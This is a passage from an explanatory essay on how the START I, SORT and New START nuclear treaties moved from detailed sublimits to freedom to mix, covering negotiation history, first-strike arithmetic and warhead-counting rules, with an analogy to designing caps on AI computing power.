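# From detailed sublimits in START I to freedom to mix in SORT and New START, and what the change implies for compute caps

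## What did each treaty limit, and what is freedom to mix?

START I, SORT and New START limited the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia between 1994 and 2026. START I (the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, limited each side's whole force and set lower limits, called sublimits, on particular kinds of missile. SORT (the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty, also called the Moscow Treaty), signed in 2002, set a single limit. New START, signed in 2010, set three. Neither SORT nor New START set a sublimit on any kind of missile, so each government could divide its allowance among land-based missiles, submarines and bombers as it chose. Arms control specialists call this freedom to mix.

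People still debate whether the two governments were wise to drop the sublimits. The question now also interests advocates of government limits on the computing power behind artificial intelligence (AI), who have to decide how detailed such limits should be.

### Missiles, submarines and bombers

All three treaties deal with strategic weapons, meaning those with the range to reach the other country's homeland. A delivery vehicle is whatever carries the warhead, and the treaties cover three kinds.

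An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a land-based rocket, and a submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) is its underwater counterpart. The 1979 *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (SALT II), which never entered into force, set the minimum range of an ICBM at 5,500 kilometres, the shortest distance between the north-eastern border of the continental United States and the north-western border of the continental Soviet Union. START I, in the text reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, defined heavy bombers broadly as any bombers that have a range above 8,000 kilometres or carry long-range nuclear cruise missiles.

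Early ballistic missiles carried one warhead each. Since the 1970s, many have carried several that can each strike a different target. These are called MIRVs, or multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (a reentry vehicle is the cone-shaped shell that protects a warhead as it falls back through the atmosphere). With MIRVs, the number of missiles no longer determines the number of warheads. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control* (2011), Russia had 176 SS-25 missiles with one warhead each in July 2009, and 104 SS-18 missiles with ten each, or 1,040 warheads. A ceiling on missiles alone would count an SS-25 and an SS-18 equally.

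The SS-18 is a heavy ICBM. Under START I, an ICBM was heavy if it weighed more than 106,000 kilograms at launch or had a throw-weight above 4,350 kilograms. Throw-weight is the payload a missile can deliver, so it roughly indicates how many warheads the missile could carry if fully loaded. Only the Soviet Union had heavy ICBMs, although the treaty's wording applied to both sides.

The SS-25 is a mobile ICBM that travels on a road vehicle instead of standing in a silo, so it is hard to find and therefore hard to destroy or count. START I lists two other missiles for mobile launchers, the Soviet SS-24 and the American Peacekeeper, which the United States ultimately kept in silos.

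### The limits

An aggregate limit is one ceiling on a whole class of things, such as all deployed strategic warheads. A sublimit is a lower ceiling on one category within that class. "Deployed" means in service, so a missile counts as deployed when it is in its launcher, which may be a silo, a submarine tube or a vehicle.

The limits below come from the texts of the *START I Treaty* (1991), SORT (the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, 2002, in the Public Papers of the Presidents), and New START (the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, 2010). The formal titles of SORT and New START begin with the same words. Every figure applies to each side separately.

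| | START I | SORT | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed delivery vehicles | 1,600 | no limit | 700 |
| – of which heavy ICBMs | 154 | no sublimit | no sublimit |
| Launchers and bombers, deployed and non-deployed | no overall limit | no limit | 800 |
| Strategic warheads | 6,000 | 1,700–2,200 | 1,550 |
| – of which on ICBMs and SLBMs | 4,900 | no sublimit | no sublimit |
| – of which on heavy ICBMs | 1,540 | no sublimit | no sublimit |
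| – of which on mobile ICBMs | 1,100 | no sublimit | no sublimit |
| Throw-weight of ICBMs and SLBMs | 3,600 tonnes | no limit | no limit |
| Signature | 31 July 1991 | 24 May 2002 | 8 April 2010 |
| Entry into force | 5 December 1994 | 1 June 2003 | 5 February 2011 |
| Date for meeting the final limits | 5 December 2001 | 31 December 2012 | 5 February 2018 |
| End | 5 December 2009 | 5 February 2011 | 5 February 2026 |

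The three warhead totals do not measure quite the same thing, because each treaty had its own counting rule. For example, START I assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, while New START counts the warheads each missile actually carries.

START I's warhead limits were nested. Each party could have up to 6,000 warheads, of which at most 4,900 could be on ballistic missiles. Of those 4,900, at most 1,540 could be on heavy ICBMs and 1,100 on mobile ICBMs. A party that filled both of these sublimits could put 2,260 more warheads on its submarine missiles and lighter silo-based missiles. The other 1,100 of the 6,000 could go only on bombers. A country with few bombers could not move the unused part of its allowance to missiles, so its total stayed below 6,000.

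The two ceilings on heavy ICBMs are equivalent, since 154 missiles with ten warheads each carry 1,540 warheads. The Soviet Union had 308 of these missiles, so it had to give up half. The United States wanted such cuts because it considered some parts of the Soviet force especially dangerous in a crisis.

START I also capped total throw-weight, which limited how much a side could load onto its missiles quickly. A government can take warheads off a missile and put them back later, but the weight the missile can lift stays the same. The treaty's outright bans included new types of heavy ICBM and ballistic missiles with more than ten warheads, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group.

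START I also required the parties to make their cuts in stages. Each was limited to 2,100 delivery vehicles and 9,150 warheads three years after entry into force, to 1,900 and 7,950 after five years, and to the final numbers after seven. The limit on ballistic missile warheads fell on the same schedule, from 8,050 to 6,750 to 4,900. The limits on heavy and mobile ICBMs applied only after seven years.

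SORT contains no schedule, no limit on missiles, submarines or bombers, and no definition of the warheads it covers. Its range of 1,700 to 2,200 warheads repeats the figures President George W. Bush announced for American forces in November 2001. Only the upper end is a constraint, since a party with 2,200 warheads or fewer on the last day of 2012 would have complied.

New START brought back a limit on delivery vehicles, in two layers. Each side could have 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, including non-deployed ones such as test launchers and the tubes of submarines under repair. The Arms Control Association, in *New START at a Glance* (2026), explains the 800 limit as a guard against "break out", in which a country keeps a large stock of empty launchers and quickly fills them. The 700 limit is much like a sublimit within the 800, but it separates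 launchers by whether they are deployed, not by whether their missiles are heavy, mobile or at sea.

START I let a country put at most about a quarter of its 6,000 allowed warheads on heavy ICBMs. New START's central limits would have let a country put all 1,550 of its allowed warheads on 155 heavy ICBMs carrying ten each, though neither side built such a force.

### The wording of freedom to mix

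Under the second sentence of Article I of SORT, each party "shall determine for itself the composition and structure" of its long-range nuclear arms, as long as it keeps to the aggregate limit. Article II(2) of New START gives each party "the right to determine for itself the composition and structure" of those arms. The two clauses are nearly identical, and neither uses the words "freedom to mix". That phrase comes from commentary, such as the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022), which uses it for both treaties.

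The idea is older than either clause. SALT II set an aggregate limit of 2,400 launchers and bombers, to fall to 2,250 in 1981, and provided that "each Party has the right to determine the composition of these aggregates". Within the aggregate, it allowed no more than 1,320 missile launchers with MIRVs and bombers with long-range cruise missiles combined. No more than 1,200 of these could be missile launchers with MIRVs, of which no more than 820 could be ICBM launchers. The treaty repeated the sentence about composition after these ceilings.

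How much a freedom-to-mix clause allows depends on the treaty's other limits. SALT II would have given the Soviet Union a right to choose its mix, and START I in effect gave both parties one, since its central limits did not force a choice between, for example, a submarine missile and a light missile in a silo. Freedom to mix was close to complete in SORT and New START because the negotiators left out the sublimits.

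### When each treaty applied

START I took more than three years to enter into force. The Soviet Union dissolved five months after signing it, and Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan carried out the Soviet obligations. The treaty remained in force for fifteen years, until 5 December 2009. The United States and Russia signed a successor, START II, in 1993. It would have banned ICBMs with MIRVs, but it never entered into force.

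Article XIV of New START ended SORT on 5 February 2011, the day New START entered into force. The U.S. Department of State gives the same account, as does the Congressional Research Service's earlier report on the treaty. The Congressional Research Service's 2022 report instead has SORT lapsing in 2012, its original expiry date.

START I and SORT overlapped from June 2003 to December 2009, and Article II of SORT confirms that START I stayed in force. During that period, each party had freedom to mix under SORT but still had to obey all of START I's sublimits. Russia could not have deployed 155 heavy ICBMs in 2005, for example, whatever SORT allowed. The sublimits lost their legal force only when START I expired.

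The other consequence was that neither country had to meet a limit on strategic warheads for a little over eight years, from the expiry of START I in December 2009 until New START's limits became binding in February 2018. SORT's limit was due at the end of 2012, but the treaty ended in early 2011, so that limit never became binding. Both countries kept cutting anyway. By the State Department's count, the United States was already down to 2,126 operationally deployed warheads by mid-2009.

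New START was due to expire after ten years, but in February 2021 the United States and Russia extended it by five years, the only extension the treaty allowed. It ended on 5 February 2026, and nothing has replaced it. The American, Chinese and Russian presidents announced no plans for nuclear arms control talks when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

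### The same choice for computing power

AI computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic operation by a computer. Developers use FLOP mainly for training, in which computers process very large amounts of data and adjust a model's internal numbers, and for inference, which means running the finished model to answer questions or do work. A compute cap is an agreed ceiling on computing power for AI. Governments could set it on the chips a country owns, the computation it uses, or single training runs. Much of the same hardware can serve for both training and inference, and for one enormous run or a thousand small ones. A single ceiling on a country's chips would therefore let that country decide the split, as SORT let Washington and Moscow decide how to divide their warheads between submarines and silos. If other governments feared one use more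 than the rest, they would want a tighter ceiling on it within the total. The obvious candidate is a per-run ceiling, which limits the computation used in any one training run.

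## Why did START I limit some missiles more tightly than others?

The silo-based SS-18, which carried ten warheads, worried American governments more than any other missile. Throughout the START negotiations, from 1982 to 1991, American officials argued that missiles like it made nuclear war more likely in a crisis, so a treaty should cut them more deeply than other weapons. Soviet officials replied that the Americans had picked out exactly the weapons in which the Soviet Union was ahead. A good deal of evidence supports both claims.

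### The arithmetic of a first strike

The American argument goes back to *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin. The historian James Cameron retraces it in *Negotiating Primacy* (*Texas National Security Review*, 2025). If two countries could each destroy most of the other's missiles by firing first, each would have a reason in a crisis to fire before it lost its own, and would know that the other did too. War could then begin without either government wanting it. Schelling and Halperin wanted arms control to reduce that pressure by favouring weapons that can survive an attack and strike back. Strategists use the term first-strike stability for a situation in which neither side gains by attacking first, even in a crisis.

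Missiles with several warheads make striking first more attractive. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker uses at least one missile for each missile it destroys, and in practice more, because some warheads miss or fail. A missile with ten warheads can destroy the missiles in several silos, so the attacker uses fewer missiles than it destroys.

Norris, Arkin and Cochran (1987), who compiled public counts of nuclear arsenals at the Natural Resources Defense Council, wrote that war planners normally assign two warheads to each target. The 308 Soviet SS-18s carried 3,080 warheads, enough to cover 1,540 silos at that rate. The United States had far fewer silos, with 1,054 ICBMs in 1982, according to Kartchner's *Soviet Policy Toward Strategic Arms Reductions, 1982-1987* (1988), and 1,000 at the end of 1987, according to Norris and colleagues. So 200 SS-18s could have covered every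 American silo in 1987, leaving 108.

Two warheads aimed at the same silo would not be certain to destroy it. If each had, say, a 70 percent chance of doing so, and the two failed independently, the pair would have a 91 percent chance. About 90 of the 1,000 American missiles would survive, and the Soviet Union would still have 1,080 SS-18 warheads in reserve.

START I cut the SS-18s to 154, with 1,540 warheads, enough to send two to each of 770 silos. An attacker could instead cover all 1,000 silos by sending two warheads to 540 of them and one to each of the other 460. If each warhead again had a 70 percent chance of destroying its silo, about 190 American missiles would survive, roughly twice as many as before the cut, and the attacker would have no heavy missiles left in reserve. The attacker could still destroy most of the silos.

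The SS-18 was also an attractive target. Two American warheads aimed at one SS-18 silo put ten Soviet warheads at risk, and 616 warheads would have covered all 308 silos. A Soviet leader who believed that an attack was coming would have had a strong reason to fire the SS-18s before losing them. American officials therefore considered a silo-based missile with many warheads worse than a submarine missile with just as many. Submarines are hard to find, so their crews do not have to fire early.

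The calculation left out other Soviet missiles that could attack silos. The 360 SS-19s, on which START I set no sublimit, carried six warheads each, or 2,160 in all, enough for two on each of 1,080 silos. The calculation also left out possible cuts to American silos. Norris and colleagues warned that a treaty could make the ratio worse, because they expected the United States to meet the new limits largely by closing silos. In their sketch of a future force with only 150 silos, Soviet heavy missiles would have carried ten warheads for every American silo, up from about three in 1987. With 250 mobile American missiles added, the ratio was still about four to one.

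A larger objection is that silos held only a small part of the American arsenal. Norris and colleagues estimated the two forces at the end of 1987 as follows.

| Warheads, end of 1987 | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| On ICBMs | 2,310 | 6,846 |
| On SLBMs | 5,632 | 3,232 |
| On bombers | 5,070 | 1,170 |
| Total | 13,012 | 11,248 |

A perfect attack on every American silo would have destroyed 18 percent of American strategic warheads and left the submarines at sea untouched. Paul Nitze, a former Pentagon official who later became one of Reagan's arms control advisers, still argued in a widely read 1976 article that Soviet superiority in weapons able to destroy silos could bring Moscow a military and political victory if deterrence failed. His claim depends on what a president would dare to do after losing the most accurate part of his force, so counting the warheads destroyed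 can't prove or disprove it.

### Bombers and mobile missiles

If the danger was surprise, bombers were a much smaller problem. In April 1982 President Ronald Reagan told his National Security Council that bombers "take 12 hours to arrive and are easier to spot" (quoted in Cameron). The other side would have time to launch its missiles before the bombers reached them. Bombers also had to get past air defences, which no treaty limited.

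Bombers were also hard to count. In the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* of 9 December 1987, the American negotiator Ronald Lehman explained that a crew can load the same aircraft with different mixtures of weapons, fuel and electronic equipment, so nobody could establish what a bomber carried on a particular day. The two sides had already agreed to count a bomber with only gravity bombs and short-range missiles as one warhead, however many weapons it carried.

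The rule suited the United States, which had more than four times as many bomber weapons as the Soviet Union. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, admitted he was not sure why the Soviets had accepted it. Marshal Sergey Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, complained at the December meeting that geography already favoured American bombers. They could use bases in places such as Spain and Guam, so they needed less fuel and could carry more missiles than Soviet aircraft flying from home.

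American officials considered early how to write this preference into a treaty. At the start of 1983, Clark sent Reagan a set of staff papers on the next round of talks, described in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*. One option capped missiles and bombers together at 1,200 and missiles alone at 850. A side with 850 missiles could have replaced some of them with bombers, but could not have given up bombers to build more missiles. START I similarly reserved 1,100 warheads for bombers, so each side could shift warheads from missiles to bombers but could not use the reserve for missiles.

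Mobile missiles were hard to find, which made them good weapons by the logic of first-strike stability but also made it hard for either government to check that the other was keeping to a limit.

The American position on mobile ICBMs wavered for years. At the start of 1983 the interagency group advised Reagan neither to ban them nor to permit them. By 1985 American negotiators were asking for a ban, and the draft treaty they presented in May 1987 contained one. Yet the United States was developing a mobile missile, the single-warhead Midgetman, and in December 1986 the administration decided to put its ten-warhead MX (Peacekeeper) missile on railway cars. Nitze warned Reagan that people would take neither the arms control position nor the weapons programme seriously if the two contradicted each other.

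American officials worried about targeting as well as verification. Cameron found internal documents in which officials conceded that mobile missiles might survive much better than fixed ones, but objected that the United States had "no ability to effectively target" them. Norris and colleagues had noticed this tension from the outside and called the American position schizophrenic, because the United States wanted its own missiles to be invulnerable and Soviet missiles to stay within its reach.

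In March 1988 Secretary of State George Shultz told Soviet Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze that Washington might accept mobile missiles if they could find a way to verify them. American officials privately had a limit of 500 to 700 warheads in mind, the Soviet side proposed 1,600, and the two sides settled on 1,100. The missiles had to stay in "restricted areas" of five square kilometres, with no more than ten in each, but could disperse over as much as 125,000 square kilometres if the owner gave notice. Washington limited mobile missiles mainly because they were hard to count and hard to hit, so this sublimit had a different purpose from the one on heavy missiles.

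### Inner ceilings before START

SALT II took its combination of freedom to mix and inner ceilings from an earlier agreement. At Vladivostok in November 1974, President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed on an equal aggregate of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers for each side. Each side could choose its own mix within that number, but no more than 1,320 of its missiles could carry MIRVs. SALT II kept this design, with the right to choose the mix set out in Article III(3), and added its two lower ceilings on missile launchers with MIRVs.

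SALT II also left the Soviet Union its 308 heavy ICBMs and gave the United States no right to build any. Reagan, who had campaigned against the treaty, called it "fatally flawed". According to Kartchner, his administration objected to the Soviet right to heavy missiles. It also objected that the treaty limited launchers instead of warheads and throw-weight, in which the Soviet Union led by about three to one. For a decade, American negotiators had wanted to "move the Russians out to sea", with more Soviet warheads on submarines and fewer in silos, but SALT II's inner ceilings were too high to achieve this.

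### From Eureka to Reykjavik, 1982–1986

Reagan presented his alternative in a speech at Eureka College on 9 May 1982. Both sides would cut their ballistic missile warheads by at least a third, to equal numbers, and put no more than half of the remainder on ICBMs. The figures in internal papers were 850 missiles and 5,000 warheads, so at most 2,500 warheads could have been on ICBMs. The Americans also wanted to reduce the SS-18s from 308 to 110.

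Domestic politics influenced the timing. Campaigns for a nuclear freeze were growing in the United States and Western Europe, and Secretary of State Alexander Haig told Reagan that he needed a dramatic proposal to put himself "on the side of the Angels".

According to the staff papers that Clark forwarded, the proposal would have required the Soviet Union to give up 58 percent of its ICBM warheads, 64 percent of its ballistic missiles and 65 percent of its heavy ICBMs. The papers warned that unless the United States also explained its concern about throw-weight, its demands might seem "an arbitrary attack" on the way the Soviets had happened to build their forces.

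Soviet leaders saw the American proposal as one-sided. Brezhnev called it "absolutely unilateral", and in July 1983 *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, argued that a treaty should reduce all delivery vehicles in one aggregate and not in "artificially singled out groups". This was an argument for freedom to mix, but Soviet negotiators did not apply it consistently. Their opening position would have limited each side to between four and six of its newest missile submarines, when the United States was relying increasingly on submarines. It would also have banned or limited long-range cruise missiles, in which the United States expected to lead. Their July 1983 offer was SALT II with lower limits, reduced from 2,250 delivery vehicles to 1,800 and from 820 ICBMs with MIRVs to 680.

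In December 1983 the Soviet delegation declined to set a date for further talks because new American medium-range missiles were arriving in Western Europe. Negotiations resumed in March 1985. That autumn the Soviets offered a 50 percent cut to 6,000 warheads, with no more than 60 percent of them on any one kind of delivery vehicle. This rule would have kept a country from concentrating its force too heavily, but it treated no kind of delivery vehicle as more dangerous than another, allowing up to 3,600 warheads on ICBMs or the same number on submarines.

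Reagan met the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, at Reykjavik in October 1986. They failed to agree on missile defence but settled on 1,600 delivery vehicles and 6,000 warheads, and Gorbachev agreed to halve the SS-18s. He rejected the other American sublimits, and the Soviet side again argued that each country should be free to divide its warheads among ICBMs, submarines and bombers.

The table below follows the warhead ceilings through the main offers, as Cameron, Kartchner and Norris and colleagues report them.

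| | All warheads | ICBMs and SLBMs together | ICBMs | Heavy ICBMs | SLBMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet offer, autumn 1985 | 6,000 | none | 3,600 | none | 3,600 |
| American offer, September 1986 | 6,000 | 4,500 | 3,000 | 1,500* | none |
| American draft treaty, May 1987 | 6,000 | 4,800 | 3,300 | 1,650* | none |
| Soviet offer, October 1987 | 6,000 | 4,800–5,300 | 3,000–3,300 | 1,540 | 1,800–2,000 |
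| Washington summit, December 1987 | 6,000 | 4,900 | not settled | 1,540 | not settled |
| START I, 1991 | 6,000 | 4,900 | none | 1,540 | none |

*The American category also covered other ICBMs with more than six warheads, such as the MX.

American offers never included a sublimit on submarine missiles. The Soviet offer of October 1987 did, and it would have required the United States to remove nearly two thirds of its 5,632 submarine warheads. Norris and colleagues predicted that Washington would never accept such a radical restructuring of its forces. They suggested instead that each side choose whether its limit of 3,000 to 3,300 warheads applied to ICBMs or to submarines.

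### Nitze and Akhromeyev, December 1987

On 9 December 1987, during Gorbachev's visit to Washington, Nitze and Akhromeyev led their delegations through a joint draft. It capped the combined number of ICBM and SLBM warheads, at a level the Americans wanted to be 4,800 and the Soviets 5,100. It also included a subceiling of 3,300, which the Soviet wording applied to ICBM "or SLBM warheads". According to the U.S. State Department record, Nitze asked to delete those three words "so that there would be freedom to mix".

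Although Nitze, the American, had used the phrase "freedom to mix," the Soviet marshal, Akhromeyev, offered more of that freedom by proposing to delete the whole 3,300-warhead subceiling. Each side could then have divided its missile warheads between land and sea in any proportion. Nitze asked why they should not keep the subceiling for ICBMs. Under his version, a country could have put all 4,800 of its missile warheads on submarines, but no more than 3,300 of them on land.

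Each delegation was asking for freedom on the type of missile where its own country had more warheads. A limit of 3,300 on ICBM warheads would have forced the Soviet Union to remove about half of its 6,846 but required no cuts from the United States, which had only 2,310. A limit of 3,300 on SLBM warheads would have forced the United States to remove about two fifths of its 5,632 but required no cuts from the Soviet Union, which had 3,232.

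Nitze said there was no inequality, because the 3,300 limit would apply to both countries. Akhromeyev granted that this might be right in formal legal terms, but said the limit would in practice be a Soviet concession, because the two countries had built their forces differently. The Soviet Union did not intend to keep more than 3,300 ICBM warheads, but he objected on principle to accepting a sublimit on land-based missiles if the Americans refused one on submarines. Lehman answered that a limit the Soviets would never reach should not trouble them, and pointed out that the SALT agreements had also placed sublimits inside aggregate limits.

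Earlier in the same meeting, Akhromeyev had been more receptive to the American proposal on throw-weight. The Americans wanted the Soviet Union to halve its total and then make the resulting level a ceiling for both countries. American throw-weight was already far below that level. Akhromeyev checked that he had understood the proposal and said he had no objection.

The summit's joint statement set the combined ceiling at 4,900 warheads, 100 above the American proposal and 200 below the Soviet one. It confirmed the limit of 1,540 warheads on 154 heavy missiles but set no separate limit for ICBMs or submarines. Negotiators kept arguing after the summit about whether to add either one, but the treaty includes neither.

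Cameron reports that State Department officials had already concluded they could do without the ICBM sublimit as long as they had the limit of 1,540 heavy ICBM warheads. The other numbers they considered essential were the total of 6,000 and the 4,800 for ballistic missiles, and they had come within 100 of the last. The ICBM sublimit would also have changed little. Norris and colleagues sketched a Soviet force that complied with the treaty and had 3,190 ICBM warheads, just under the 3,300 limit the Americans wanted.

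But the United States would have to make a large concession to keep the ICBM sublimit. Moscow would accept it only alongside a limit on submarines, where the United States had most of its missile warheads and was about to deploy a better missile. Kartchner noted press reports that the Americans were ready to trade the sublimit for Soviet concessions elsewhere.

### The Soviet case against restructuring

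Soviet officials appealed to geography as well as equality. Yuri Andropov, who succeeded Brezhnev in 1982, told a West German magazine that the United States was a sea power and the Soviet Union a land power, so most Soviet nuclear weapons were based on land. A treaty that cut land-based missiles but spared submarines would leave the American force largely unchanged and require the Soviet Union to rebuild its own. An internal Soviet analysis of the American sublimits, quoted by Cameron, predicted "a complete and expensive destruction of the structure of our strategic forces".

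The sea also did not look especially safe to Moscow. The Soviet Union had deployed its first submarine missile with MIRVs only in 1979, nine years after the United States began putting MIRVs on its missiles, and the US Navy could track and destroy Soviet submarines. Following the American advice to move warheads to sea would have shifted them from a strong branch of the Soviet forces to a weaker one.

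Soviet officials also disputed what made a weapon dangerous. Kartchner, though generally hostile to the Soviet position, saw that the two governments used "destabilizing" in different senses. The Americans meant weapons that an enemy could easily destroy on the ground, because their owner would be under pressure to fire them early. The Soviets meant weapons that could arrive with little warning, such as cruise missiles and submarine missiles fired from nearby waters.

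The same disagreement ran through the debate on throw-weight. In a 1985 interview, Akhromeyev said that accuracy mattered more than payload, and that doubling a warhead's accuracy was worth an eightfold increase in its explosive power. American planners used the same rule of thumb. A warhead's effect on a hardened silo rises with the two-thirds power of its yield and falls with the square of its typical miss distance, so halving the miss distance quadruples the effect, as does multiplying the yield by eight. By this rule, a small, accurate missile can threaten silos as well as a large, inaccurate one, so a limit on throw-weight would have restrained Soviet missiles more than the new American ones.

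The Soviets had to worry about their silos too, because these held 75 percent of their strategic warheads in 1980, by American estimates, compared with 24 percent for the United States. Soviet planners had calculated in 1979 that about 300 of their ICBMs would survive an American first strike, while American analysts thought as many as 650 might. Kartchner expected a new American submarine missile, the Trident II, to give the United States its first significant ability to destroy hardened targets, such as silos, from the sea. Norris and colleagues sketched a future American force whose 17 Trident submarines carried 3,264 warheads, enough to aim two at each of 1,632 silos. The Soviet Union had 1,392 ICBMs at the end of 1987, some of them mobile rather than in silos.

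Moscow gave way on heavy missiles partly because some Soviet officials agreed with the Americans. Foreign ministry experts thought that depending on vulnerable silo missiles was dangerous for the Soviet Union itself, and they wanted more mobile missiles, submarines and bombers. Kartchner also suspected that Moscow was giving up missiles it already regarded as vulnerable.

Gorbachev cared little about advantages in one weapon or another so long as the Soviet Union could retaliate, and he wanted to save money and improve relations with the West. He knew how lopsided the exchange was and complained to Secretary of State James Baker that American concessions were "just sunflower seeds". By the summer of 1991 he was hurrying to finish the treaty before a summit of the leading industrial countries in London, where he hoped to get financial aid.

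### Stability or advantage?

American officials presented START I to the Senate as a joint effort to make nuclear war less likely, and most historians have treated it the same way. General Colin Powell, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, testified that the treaty achieved stability by reducing the most destabilising weapons, above all ICBMs with several warheads. Cameron argues instead that the Reagan and Bush administrations borrowed the language of Schelling and Halperin to justify cutting the Soviet forces they feared, while leaving their own most modern weapons nearly free of limits.

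His best evidence is private remarks by American officials. Crowe told Reagan, "We want to affect their force structure," and officials noted among themselves that the ICBM sublimit would sharply constrain the Soviets but have little effect on the United States.

The handling of sea-launched cruise missiles supports the same conclusion. These missiles are accurate, fly low and give little warning, and Akhromeyev said in December 1987 that there could be no treaty without limits on them. The Americans answered that they could not verify such limits. The two governments only declared how many nuclear ones they planned to deploy, and each promised to deploy no more than 880. These missiles did not count toward the treaty's ceilings and were not subject to inspection. Frank Carlucci, Reagan's last defense secretary, thought the Soviets wanted the limits because they could not match the American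 technology.

None of this shows that the sublimit on heavy missiles was a pretext. Even Cameron accepts that the SS-18 was vulnerable, carried a large share of Soviet warheads and threatened hardened targets, so a treaty designed purely for stability would have cut it too. The 4,900 ceiling on ballistic missile warheads also required cuts from the United States. Norris and colleagues estimate that it had 7,942 of them at the end of 1987, so it would have to give up about 38 percent. Whatever American officials intended, a Soviet force that relied more on submarines, bombers and mobile launchers would put Soviet leaders under less pressure to fire first.

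Both readings make the same prediction about the SS-18, but they differ over the Trident II and mobile missiles. A government concerned only with stability would have restrained an accurate new submarine missile that threatened Soviet silos, and would have welcomed Soviet missiles that could hide. The United States refused any separate limit on submarine missiles and sought for years to ban mobile ones, partly because it could not target them. Cameron's reading fits these facts better. His case is weaker on the mobile missiles in the final treaty, because Washington eventually allowed 1,100 warheads on them, although he adds that confining the launchers to small restricted areas made them easier to track.

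The preference for submarines over silos also continued after the Soviet Union dissolved. START II's ban on MIRVs covered only ICBMs, so submarine missiles could have kept theirs.

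## How did the treaties count warheads, and how much of each cut was real?

START I's ceilings applied to a calculated number of warheads, not an actual count. The treaty text, as reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2016), limits the "warheads attributed to" each kind of missile. SORT and New START dropped this calculation along with the sublimits, and each replaced it with something different. Part of the fall in the headline ceiling from 6,000 to 2,200 and then to 1,550 came from warheads that the two countries took out of service, and part came from warheads that no longer counted.

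### Attributed, declared and sampled

Under START I, each side counted the other's silos, submarine tubes, mobile launchers and bombers, and multiplied them by an agreed number of warheads for each type. Every launcher counted as if it held a missile carrying its type's full number of warheads, which was usually the largest number with which the owner had tested the missile (Congressional Research Service, 2022). Satellites can photograph a silo but not the warheads on the missile inside, so the rule let each side do most of the counting from orbit. The count was often too high. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' fact sheet *New START Treaty* (2010), this was deliberate, because the count reflected "upload potential", the number of warheads a country could quickly add to its missiles.

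A country that carried fewer warheads than the agreed number could claim the lower figure only through a formal process called downloading, which the treaty restricted. The treaty allowed at most 1,250 downloaded warheads, on no more than three existing types of missile, according to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, *START* (1991). The Soviet SS-N-18 submarine missile used up 896 of the Soviet allowance, leaving 354 for everything else. A country had to remove the same number of warheads from every missile at an ICBM base, or from every missile on the submarines based near a particular ocean. If an ICBM lost more than two warheads, its owner had to fit a new platform for the remaining ones and destroy the old platforms, which made it harder to put the warheads back. Heavy ICBMs could not be downloaded.

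The rule undercounted bomber warheads. An American bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads but could carry 20 missiles, and a Soviet one counted as eight but could carry 16. These lower counts applied to the first 150 such American bombers and the first 180 Soviet ones. Any additional bombers counted at their full load.

SORT had no counting rule. The United States counted what it called operationally deployed warheads, meaning those on missiles in service plus the weapons stored at bomber bases for use on the aircraft, and left out submarines under overhaul. Russia counted no bomber weapons, because none were on the aircraft. American negotiators had refused START I's rules because they wanted to keep launchers after removing their warheads. Each side was to report its total only once, at the end of 2012, but SORT ended early, so neither had to.

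According to the Congressional Research Service's 2011 report on SORT, START I inspectors checked that a missile carried no more than its attributed number of warheads, but they might not have been able to tell how many fewer it carried. American officials had suggested new inspections for this purpose, but the two sides could not agree on them before signing SORT and did not return to the subject until 2006.

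New START counts the reentry vehicles on each deployed missile, so two missiles of the same type can count as different numbers of warheads. This suited the US Navy, which put different numbers of warheads on its Trident submarine missiles. The *START I* rule would have counted every Trident as carrying eight, according to *New START* by the former diplomat Steven Pifer (2010). The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, which the Obama administration prepared for the Senate, adds that conventional warheads on these missiles also count. Decoys and ballast do not, and inspectors may use radiation detectors to confirm that such objects are not nuclear.

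Each bomber counts as one warhead, however many it can carry. Neither country keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers day to day, so counting the weapons actually on board would have given zero. In its analysis, the administration describes counting one per bomber as a compromise between counting zero and accounting for the bombers' ability to load weapons from storage. It also argues that bombers are too slow for a first strike, much as Reagan had told his advisers in 1982.

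### One force under three rules

A hypothetical force with roughly American proportions shows how much the three rules differ. It has 400 ICBMs that carry one warhead each but are of a type attributed three. Its 240 submarine missiles carry four warheads each and are of a type attributed eight. It also has 60 bombers, attributed ten warheads each, and 300 weapons stored at the bombers' bases.

| Illustrative force | START I | SORT, American method | New START |
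|---|---|---|---|
| 400 ICBMs | 1,200 | 400 | 400 |
| 240 SLBMs | 1,920 | 960 | 960 |
| 60 bombers | 600 | 300 | 60 |
| Total | 3,720 | 1,660 | 1,420 |

Switching from START I's rule to New START's lowers the total by 62 percent, although the owner has not moved a single warhead.

If the owner now loads every missile to its attributed number, the START I total stays at 3,720, because the rule already assumed full missiles. The New START total rises from 1,420 to 3,180, about twice that treaty's ceiling. If the owner instead leaves the missiles alone and stores 1,200 weapons at the bomber bases rather than 300, the START I and New START totals stay the same, and only the American method under SORT counts the extra 900.

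The treaties also treat retired missiles differently. If the owner takes 100 ICBMs out of their silos and leaves the silos intact, the SORT and New START totals fall by 100, but the START I total does not change. Under START I, a silo counted until its owner dug it out to a depth of eight metres or blew it up to a depth of six. New START also allows a country to fill a silo with gravel or disable it by another method it chooses. The other side can ask to see that method but cannot reject it.

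### The forces of July 2009

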